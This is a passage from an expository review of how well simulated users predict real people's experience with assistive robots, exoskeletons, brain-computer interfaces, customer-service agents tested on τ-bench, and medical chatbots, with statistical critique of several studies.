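### Care robots and bodies of one height

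In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) had real people try virtual care robots that had trained only with simulated people. Participants wore a headset and held two controllers, and the program moved a virtual body to match their own. They could see a robot arm bring a spoon toward them but could not feel it, and a bad control policy couldn't hurt them.

The team trained eight policies, one for each combination of two robots and four tasks. The robots were the PR2, which is free-standing, and the Jaco, an arm fixed to the wheelchair. The tasks were feeding, giving a drink, scratching an itch on the arm and washing the arm in bed. Each policy had 50,000 practice trials of 20 seconds. The simulated person was a man or woman of average size, who took up a random arm or head position at the start of each trial and then held still.

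In early tests with members of the laboratory, some robots moved away from the person they were supposed to help. The PR2 drew back from someone it was meant to wash, and the Jaco's arm ended up behind the wheelchair. The team traced this to the simulated bodies, whose torso height did not vary within each sex and whose waists never bent. The policies' inputs include the position of the person's head or arm joints, so someone who was shorter or leaned forward produced inputs outside the range covered in training.

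The team then varied torso height by 20 centimeters, let each of the three waist joints start up to 10 degrees off center, and trained eight new policies. Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 tried both sets of policies. The table gives success rates.

| Task and robot | First policies, simulated people | First policies, real people | Revised policies, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
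| Feeding, Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking, PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Drinking, Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching, PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Scratching, Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Washing, PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Washing, Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 33% | 46% |

With the first policies, both robots averaged 46% success in simulation. With people, the PR2 succeeded 50% of the time and the Jaco 16%. The wrong body model had therefore hurt the Jaco far more than the PR2, a large differential bias.

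The revised policies did about as well with simulated people as the first ones had. Real participants, however, disagreed on average that the first policies had helped them and agreed that the revised ones had. Both averages differed significantly from neutral.

The success rates are less convincing than the ratings. The Jaco got worse at feeding, and neither robot ever washed off the 30% of marks that counted as success, although both came closer. Each participant tried each combination once, so a pass rate should be a multiple of 12.5%, but the reported 45% and 42% are not. Participants also practiced only with the revised policies, which may have made those policies easier to use.

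The PR2 fed real people more successfully than simulated ones, even with the first policies. Participants could lean toward the spoon, while the simulated people held still. As in the virtual houses, people probably made up for some of the robot's mistakes.

### Simulated pilots

In shared control, a person steers a machine and software corrects the steering. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) tested software of this kind, called a copilot, in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player can see the flags, so the copilot has to work out from the player's steering where to land.

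The copilot estimates the value Q of every possible action. It rules out the poor ones, then takes whichever remaining action is closest to what the pilot did. An action a remains available if

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min),

where Q_min and Q_max are the values of the worst and best actions. The number α sets how much freedom the pilot has. At α = 0 the copilot always takes the action it rates best, and at α = 1 the pilot has full control. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 6 and 0 points. At α = 0.5 the first two remain available, and at α = 0.2 only the first does.

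Reddy and colleagues made two of their simulated pilots by impairing an expert program that landed 72% of the time. The laggy pilot repeated its last action with 85% probability, like someone with slow reactions. The noisy pilot acted at random 30% of the time. The third, called the sensor pilot, pushed sideways toward the flags and ignored gravity.

| Simulated pilot | Landed alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed alone | Crashed with copilot |
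|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| None (copilot only) | – | 3% | – | 16% |

Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with a copilot. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot, so the benefit carried over from simulated pilots to people. The paper shows the human success rates only in a chart, but its test statistic, F(1,11) = 165, implies that the average improvement was about 3.7 times the standard deviation of the improvements across participants. The size of the benefit is harder to compare between simulated pilots and people, because the team gave the spacecraft sturdier legs after finding the normal game too hard for people, and trained the copilot further on each person's flights.

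The simulated pilots were less reliable for choosing between copilots. Reddy and colleagues also paired copilots with pilots they had not trained with. With the sensor pilot, the copilot trained with that pilot landed 46% of the time, and the copilot trained with the noisy pilot landed 10% of the time. With the laggy pilot, the noisy-trained copilot did better, landing 38% of the time compared with 31%, though with 100 flights each, that smaller gap could be chance.

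Later results also depended on the choice of simulated user. *AvE* (2020) rewards a copilot for keeping the spacecraft easy to control. The copilot outperformed its baseline with every simulated pilot except the laggy one, with which it tied, so a team that had simulated only slow reactions would have seen no benefit. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) tested three kinds of assistance with each of three simulated users, which makes it harder for a method to win merely because it was designed for the simulated user in the test.

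Reddy and colleagues also compared two copilots that used the pilot's steering differently. One explicitly inferred the landing site from a model of how pilots steer, and the other took the steering as a raw input and learned how to use it. With the laggy pilot, the copilot that inferred the landing site did better. But its model assumed a nearly optimal pilot, which was close to correct because the laggy pilot was an optimal one with delays. The human studies used only the copilot without explicit inference, so they don't show whether the advantage would hold with people.

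In a second human study, four people tried to land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the camera had to face. It had first trained in a simulation that treated the drone as a single point, with perfect sensors and no outside forces. People rarely reached the pad on their own but did so consistently with the copilot. When flying alone, they steered throughout the flight, but with the copilot they first turned the camera toward the object and then let the copilot do most of the flying. The simulated pilots could not have discovered this division of labor. Reddy and colleagues call the drone evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants.

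### Faster help that people may not prefer

As in the cooking game, a score doesn't show which kind of help people prefer. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) studied this with real people steering a robot arm. It compared two methods that infer what the person is reaching for. The cautious method waits until it is fairly confident of the target before helping. The eager method starts at once with movements that suit all the likely targets, such as turning a fork to face the plate before it is clear which bite the person wants.

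In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the eager method than with the cautious one (p = .006), moved the joysticks less, and recognized that the eager method was faster. Javdani and colleagues had expected them to clearly prefer it, but on a scale from 1 (the cautious method) to 7 (the eager one), their average preference was 2.9, which isn't significantly different from the neutral 4. People felt more in control with the cautious method (p = .007), and one participant disliked the feeling that the eager method had "a mind of its own".

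The second task was harder. Participants had to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. The team analyzed data from 22 people. The eager method was again faster than the cautious one, and this time people also ranked it higher (p = .006). The cautious method could not confidently identify the target 69% of the time, and by the time it began to help, people had already done the hardest part, turning the fork. The cautious method was not significantly faster than steering without help.

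Speed was therefore a reasonable guide to people's preferences in the feeding task but not in the grasping task, where steering was easy enough that they may not have wanted much help. If the methods had been tested with a simulated pilot and scored on time and effort, the eager method would probably have scored better in both tasks.

Javdani and colleagues also tested a fully automatic robot, which chose the bite itself and was the fastest option. On average, participants ranked it below steering without help, but the difference was not significant. One complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Participants did not name a bite before the automatic trials, so the success rate could not count a wrong bite as a failure. A simulated diner would have a favorite bite only if its designers thought to include one. All the participants were able-bodied. People who depend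 on such an arm at every meal are harder to recruit and might weigh speed against control differently.

### Brain-controlled cursors and the feedback loop

A brain–computer interface lets a paralyzed person move a cursor by intending to move. Electrodes record the firing of some of the person's neurons, and a program called a decoder turns that activity into a cursor velocity.

The easiest way to test a decoder is on recordings. Researchers record neurons during a known movement, run the decoder on the recording, and measure how closely the decoded movement matches the real one. The recording serves as a very simple simulated human that never reacts to the decoder.

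When someone actually uses the interface, the steps form a loop:

1. The person sees the cursor and the target, and intends a movement.
2. Their neurons fire in a pattern related to that intention.
3. The decoder reads the latest activity and sets the cursor's velocity.
4. The cursor moves, though not quite as intended.
5. The person sees the error and intends a correction, which changes the firing.

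A test on recordings leaves out the user's corrections, so it penalizes errors that a person would easily correct and gives too little weight to delays that would interfere with correcting them. Suppose a decoder averages neural activity over the last 300 milliseconds. Averaging removes noise and smooths the decoded path, but the activity is on average 150 milliseconds old, and a cursor moving at 10 centimeters a second travels 1.5 centimeters in that time. A 50-millisecond window reduces that distance to 0.25 centimeters. The path is more jittery, but the person can correct it sooner.

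John Cunningham and colleagues tested this trade-off in *A Closed-Loop Human Simulator* (2011), a study of feedback control in these interfaces. Healthy people controlled a cursor through synthetic neural signals, which a program generated from their arm movements. Windows of 100 to 300 milliseconds worked best on recorded data, but people controlled the cursor best with windows of 25 to 50 milliseconds. The team then confirmed the advantage of short windows in a monkey that controlled a cursor with its own neurons.

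*Less is more* (Alcolea, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with 48 people. Participants wore a glove that tracked 19 joint angles, and a neural network turned their movements into artificial firing rates for 45 to 82 neurons. Each person used one of four decoders on four visits, each time trying to move a cursor to up to 64 targets and hold it on each one for half a second.

Three of the decoders could output any velocity. Their users hit 26%, 39% and 56% of the targets. The fourth chose from nine options (stop, or slow or fast in each of four directions) and blended them when the choice was uncertain. Its users hit 93%. They lost fine control of speed and direction, but the cursor wandered less and was easier to stop.

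For each visit, Alcolea and colleagues also measured how accurately the decoder reproduced the movements used to calibrate it. This accuracy had no detectable relationship with the number of targets the person then hit (r = −0.03), so it would have been almost no help in predicting which decoders people could use.

The synthetic neurons were a much better guide. A monkey with implanted electrodes later succeeded on 61% of trials with the nine-option decoder and 37% with a conventional one. This test used only one monkey, and it was not an exact repeat because the people had not tried the conventional decoder. But the better of the two weakest decoders in the human experiment had also outperformed the other in an earlier study with two monkeys. These experiments simulated recordings from inside the brain, which are hard to obtain, and kept a real person to see and correct the errors.

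A fully simulated user can also be useful if the simulation includes the feedback loop between user and device. Willett, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, fitted a model of feedback control to each of three participants in a clinical trial. The models predicted how the participants' control of a cursor would change with different decoder settings. Each model needed data from the person it represented, so this approach reduces human testing but doesn't remove it.

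### An exoskeleton trained without human tests

The clearest success for simulation here is a motorized hip exoskeleton, which helps its wearer swing their legs. Tuning one for walking by measuring the wearer's energy use can take more than half an hour per person. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller in simulation in under eight hours on one graphics processor, then tested it on people without further tuning.

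The simulated person has 208 muscles and joints with 50 degrees of freedom. Three neural networks were trained together. The first learned to move like a real person from ten seconds each of recorded walking, running and stair climbing. The second learned which muscles to activate to produce those movements. The third controlled the exoskeleton and received more reward when the muscles worked less and the body kept its balance.

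Two features probably helped the controller work outside the simulation. The team modeled the straps as springs and dampers, because a soft strap doesn't pass on all of a motor's force. They also randomly varied muscle strength and the exoskeleton's mass, friction and delays during training, so that the controller could not depend on exact values. Erickson and colleagues did much the same when they varied torso height. The finished controller needs only the angle and speed of each thigh, which two small sensors can measure.

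Eight people tested each activity. The table compares their energy use with the exoskeleton and without it, after subtracting what they used at rest.

| Activity | Without exoskeleton (watts per kg) | With assistance (watts per kg) | Average saving | Range across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2.91 | 2.19 | 24.3% | 19.9–30.8% |
| Running | 8.25 | 7.19 | 13.1% | 7.6–20.8% |
| Climbing stairs | 5.54 | 4.66 | 15.4% | 8.7–25.7% |

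Every participant saved energy in every activity they tested, despite carrying a 3.2-kilogram exoskeleton. Only eight people tested each activity, but the small sample matters less because the benefit was so consistent. The study is good evidence that a controller trained on a simulated body can be useful, but weaker evidence that simulation can be used to choose the better of two controllers, since the main comparison was with wearing no exoskeleton.

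### Why a body may be easier to simulate than a choice

Muscles and bones work by the same mechanics in everyone, and much of the difference between two bodies is in quantities such as height, weight and strength. A developer who doesn't know a wearer's strength can train the controller across a plausible range. It is much harder to list what a person might plausibly want, or how they might respond to an assistant that guesses wrong.

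The exoskeleton study also had a simple goal. Almost everyone who walks wants to stay upright and would welcome using less effort, so the controller didn't have to infer personal preferences. Walking gives frequent chances to recover from mistakes. A badly timed push may waste a little energy without affecting the next stride.

A simulation with accurate physics can still be wrong about how people respond to assistance. *Coupled exoskeleton assistance simplifies control and maintains metabolic benefits* kept its simulated walkers to a normal gait, but real users often change their gait when a device helps them, so its predicted energy savings could be wrong for devices that change gait a lot. *Springs vs. motors* notes that earlier exoskeleton simulations have not always agreed with experiments. Luo and colleagues' simulated person could adjust its muscles and movements while the controller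 was learning, but it was still rewarded for staying close to the recorded gait.

Luo and colleagues' controller stops assisting and leaves the wearer in full control if the hip's range of motion differs from the recordings by more than 50%. They trained it for able-bodied people and say that it is not directly applicable to people with impaired gaits or amputations. They propose building those differences into the simulated body, but have not yet tested such controllers with patients.

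## Customer-service agents tested with language-model users

A customer-service agent usually works through text alone, so a language model can simulate the customer. Many published scores for such agents come from the τ-bench test and its successors. Two teams have repeated τ-bench with people in place of the simulated customers, so we can compare how the same agent did on the same tasks with both.

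### How τ-bench scores an agent

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set their tasks in an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). A task runs like this:

1. A language model receives a hidden instruction that says who the customer is and what they want. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard is full-size with a colored backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.
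2. The agent, also a language model, receives the company's policies and tools for reading and changing its database. It does not see the customer's instruction.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer asked for, such as the amount of a refund.

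The agent succeeds only if both checks pass, with no partial credit. The program can't distinguish the agent's mistakes from the simulated customer's, so if the customer forgets about the backlight and accepts the wrong keyboard, the agent fails the task.

Yao and colleagues also report a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of 43%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

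Agents have improved a lot since then. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed 81.6% of retail tasks, 89.3% of airline tasks and 98.2% of tasks in a newer telecom setting. As agents get better, the simulated customer's mistakes account for more of the remaining failures. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor that added telecom, two people checked each conversation for such mistakes and found at least one in 40% of retail, 47% of airline and 16% of telecom conversations. The mistakes made the task impossible to complete in 12%, 13% and 6% of conversations, respectively. At those rates, even a perfect agent would score only about 88% in retail. Newer simulated customers presumably make fewer such mistakes, since GLM-5.2's telecom score is above 94%, the maximum possible at a 6% rate.

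Changing the simulated customer may also change which agent scores higher. *J-tau* compares its results with another Japanese version, whose simulated customer has different instructions and causes fewer failures. In retail, gpt-oss-120b beat Kimi-K3 by 75.7% to 49.1% on one version and lost by 62.9% to 69.0% on the other. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the customer's instructions might not explain the whole change.

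### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate differed by up to 9 points. The rates with three of the four customer models were within about 4 points of one another, and the rate was highest with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 is a newer model, so the tasks may have been in its training data, which could explain part of its lead.

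To choose a smaller set of tasks for the human study, the team ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these 18 tasks. The team removed names and personality hints from the instructions so that participants would write in their own way.

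Their main measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The measure counts errors that would cancel out in an overall average. Suppose the agent succeeds with 30% of simulated customers on hard tasks and 70% on easy ones, but with 50% of people on both. If half of the tasks are hard, the average success rate is 50% with both groups, but the calibration error is 20 points.

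With participants in the United States, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%, close to its rate with simulated users, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The gaps were largest on tasks where the agent had succeeded with simulated users zero or three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

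### How much of the gap is chance

Part of this pattern would appear even if the simulated customers were perfect. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it in all five runs. If we select tasks because they had no successes, the agent will have failed some of them by chance, and we should expect it to do better on the selected tasks in new runs, with any customer.

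If we assume every true success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the runs, a task that succeeds in k of five runs has an expected success rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Successes in five simulated runs | Simulated rate | Expected rate in new simulated runs | Rate with US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

The gap shrinks from 31 points to about 17 on the hardest tasks, but only from 21 to 18 on the moderate ones. With just three tasks at each level, chance in which tasks were picked would typically shift these expected rates by about 7 and 10 points, respectively. Each remaining gap is roughly twice that size, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

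The result for the hardest tasks also depends on the starting assumption. The agent completed 68% of all retail tasks, so high success rates were probably more common than low ones. If the starting assumption favors easy tasks enough to give an average success rate of 67%, the expected rate on the hardest tasks rises to 25%, only 6 points below the rate with people, and the gap on the moderate tasks widens to 24 points. The evidence is therefore stronger that simulation overestimates success on moderate tasks than that it underestimates success on the hardest ones.

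The same effect inflates the calibration error. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, a perfect simulator would show an error of about 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 points measured. Rerunning the simulated customers on the 18 chosen tasks and using only the new scores would have removed most of this problem.

### Dialect and age

In the United States, the team recruited White participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

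| Age | Success, Standard | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The agent did 11 points worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English (SAE). After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, SAE speakers had about 1.8 times the odds of success (p < .001). Among people aged 55 and over, SAE speakers had about 3.5 times the odds (p = .001), but that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

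The reason is less clear. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length and were about equally polite, but when helping AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2%). The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race or anything else that differed between the groups.

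The higher calibration error for AAVE speakers largely reflects their lower success rate, because the error can't be smaller than the gap between the average success rates with simulated and real users. The simulated average was 50%, which is 10.6 points above the rate for AAVE speakers and 0.6 points below the rate for Standard American English speakers. Still, a company that tested only with these simulated customers would have had no warning that its agent worked worse for one group.

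The agent's success rate varied less between countries. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it succeeded with 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and these differences were not statistically significant.

### Who caused the failure

An agent can have a lower success rate with people without performing worse. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone caused 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people.

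If those shares hold for all failures, the agent's own mistakes caused about 24% of conversations with simulated customers to fail but only about 13% of those with US participants, so by that measure the agent did better with people.

Some of the participants' mistakes probably came from acting out someone else's request. A participant can easily overlook a condition in a paragraph of instructions, such as the one about the keyboard's backlight. Someone exchanging her own keyboard is less likely to forget which one she wants, though she might not have decided yet. The test doesn't cover undecided customers either.

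### All 165 tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people do every retail and airline task, which avoids the problem of choosing tasks by their scores. The agent was GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of US residents each did the full set, for 495 conversations in total. The team then compared the participants with 31 models playing the customer.

A language model screened the human conversations and removed those where participants had not followed the instructions or had answered the survey carelessly. One researcher checked 51 conversations by hand. Of the 36 the model had accepted, 34 were good, but so were 6 of the 15 it had rejected. The screening makes sense for a role-playing study, but it probably raises the human success rate, because confused or careless customers are more likely to get the wrong result.

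The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 14 percentage points higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer. It was lower with the four models fine-tuned to behave like users or people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

A well-chosen simulated customer reproduced this agent's success rates about as well as a different group of people did. The team grouped tasks by the agent's average success across all the simulated customers, so luck in a few runs mattered much less than in the 18-task study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of the 31 models, ahead of GPT-4o. Its error was 0.081, or 8.1 points, the same as between one group of people and another. The lowest of 31 figures is partly luck, and the median was 0.123.

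### The User-Sim Index

The larger differences were in how simulated customers behaved and how they rated the agent. Zhou and colleagues combine these with the calibration error in a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 measures communication style, such as politeness and message length. D2 measures how much information customers give and how early they give it. D3 measures how they ask questions and express doubt, and D4 measures how often they show frustration, make accusations or change approach. Eval measures how closely the simulated customer's survey answers match real people's.

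Each D score averages several comparisons. If a behavior has rate M among simulated customers and H among people, its score is 100 · 2 · min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives 100 · 30.6/64.3, or about 48. For short messages (1.0% and 29.0%), the score is about 7.

| Customer | Style (D1) | Information (D2) | Questions and doubt (D3) | Reactions (D4) | Ratings (Eval) | ECE | Index |
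|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

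DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, almost 17 points below the human figure. In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and ZIP code when asked to identify himself, and the conversation took eight turns. As the user in the same task, GPT-4o explained itself in full sentences, thanked the agent, and needed three turns. It also expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate.

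For a developer who mainly wants an accurate success rate, the calibration error is more useful than the index, because an extra 10 points of calibration error lowers the index by only 1.7 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a calibration error of 34 points and still ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index, although Claude's error was only 8 points.

The index may also miss serious faults in simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested its behavioral part on a different kind of work, in which users and agents build things like web apps. They altered simulated users in ten ways to make them worse, such as giving them a different goal, removing their requirements or telling them to approve broken work. The behavioral part detected none of these changes, while three other sets of measures each detected five or six. It compares how often certain words and types of message appear, and these rates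 can stay much the same when a user pursues the wrong goal.

UserLM-8B, the larger of the fine-tuned user models by Naous and colleagues, had seemed natural in ordinary chatbot conversations but was less realistic as a customer. It gave 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It was trained on people's conversations with a chatbot rather than on customer-service conversations. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that models with at most a billion parameters, about an eighth of UserLM-8B's size, could imitate real customers well after fine-tuning. Human judges and a program trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones both gave very low realism scores to conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning may therefore work better when the training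 conversations closely match the task.

### The database check and the customer's opinion

Participants' judgments bore little relation to the results of the automatic check, even though a τ-bench task, unlike tutoring or medical advice, has a single correct result and should be easy to grade. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same whether the conversation passed or failed.

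Participants could be wrong about whether a task had succeeded. They couldn't see the database, so they could be satisfied even if the agent sent a refund to the wrong card. The check also passes an agent that correctly refuses a request that company policy forbids, though the customer may reasonably say that the task failed.

Some of the tasks were themselves faulty. Researchers at Princeton published a cleaned set of airline tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, after finding problems such as instructions with past dates that made the request impossible. Faulty tasks lower an agent's scores with both real and simulated customers, so they affect the scores themselves more than the gap between them.

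### Rewriting the customer's instructions

Simulated customers may be too polite and too forthcoming, so Zhou and colleagues tried prompting GPT-5-mini to play a more difficult customer on 50 tasks. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
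| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite and volunteered less information at the start, but it expressed too much uncertainty, and the agent's success rates with it matched those with people less closely. The test used only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might have worked.

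When Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to limit its politeness, 11 of their 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as evidence that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But with five runs per task, and under the same equal-likelihood assumption as before, about 11 tasks would move by chance even if the prompt stayed the same. Overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, only three fewer successes in 90 runs. They also gave simulated customers a name and city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria, so this was not a reliable fix either.

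An automated search guided by human conversations did better. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) started with a program that writes ten personas for each task, such as a distracted commuter or someone wary of sharing personal details. A language model repeatedly edited the program, and the search favored versions that produced conversations similar to those Zhou and colleagues had collected from people. In retail, the average of the four behavioral scores rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people.

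The search was rewarded for matching much the same behaviors these scores measure, so a separate test by human judges is more convincing. Sixteen people read 87 conversations and judged the customer to be human 80.4% of the time with the new personas, 80.0% with real people, and 46.5% with the standard simulated customer. Neither test measured whether an agent succeeds as often with these personas as with people.

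### One agent at a time

Both human replications used a single agent, so they can't show whether simulated customers would rank two agents correctly, or whether an agent that works out what a customer wants would keep its advantage over one that only follows explicit requests. Zhou and colleagues tried a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five of the simulated customers. The index ranked those customers in a similar order, but no people used the second agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks, which could also help correct the simulated scores.

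*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested two customer-service agents with people. Both were versions of Google's Gemma 4, one trained on successful conversations with standard simulated customers and the other on a mixture that included the new personas. The version trained on the mixture did better with simulated customers who were skeptical, impatient, confused or incoherent. In 239 conversations with 36 people, it also succeeded more often (36.4% versus 29.5%).

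The order was therefore the same, but the 7-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 6 points if the conversations were split evenly between the agents. A language model also gave people some help by suggesting what they might say next and revealing the facts of the task a few at a time.

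## Medical advice, tutoring and writing

In conversations about medical advice or tutoring, the result depends heavily on what the user knows and how she words it, and a simulated user can easily get these wrong. Someone with a sudden headache may not know which of her symptoms matter, and a stuck student may not know what to ask, whereas a customer returning a lamp knows what she wants and can look up the order number.

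### A trial of chatbots for medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The cause could be meningitis or a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

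Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. Three groups each got help from a different language model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses, with at most two from each person.

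The team also gave the scenarios straight to the three models, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Compared with people who used a chatbot, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group named one. The chatbots therefore seem to have made people worse at this task. They gave no detectable help with choosing the right level of care, which both groups did at about the same rate.

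A developer who had tested only with simulated patients would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the comparison that matters most to a health service, between offering a chatbot and leaving people to search for themselves. The simulated patients beat the human control group by at least 12 points on identifying conditions and by roughly 14 on choosing a level of care.

The trial also has limits. Participants were not ill, and they read their symptoms from a page that also described their lifestyle and medical history. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms better, or be too frightened to describe them well. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may already know something about. The models date from 2024.

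### Two places where information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 91% to 99% of the time when they had the full scenario. The drop came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the missing symptoms came up later, sometimes because the model asked. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back details to test the model.

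The second loss was larger. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but under 34.5% of people's final answers included one. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions and a person then named 1.3. The doctors' list included 34% of the suggested conditions and 39% of the named ones, so people did barely better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

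The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest on average. The differences between models were small, but a developer who scored only the model's side of the conversation could have picked the wrong model.

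### A patient with GPT-4o's knowledge

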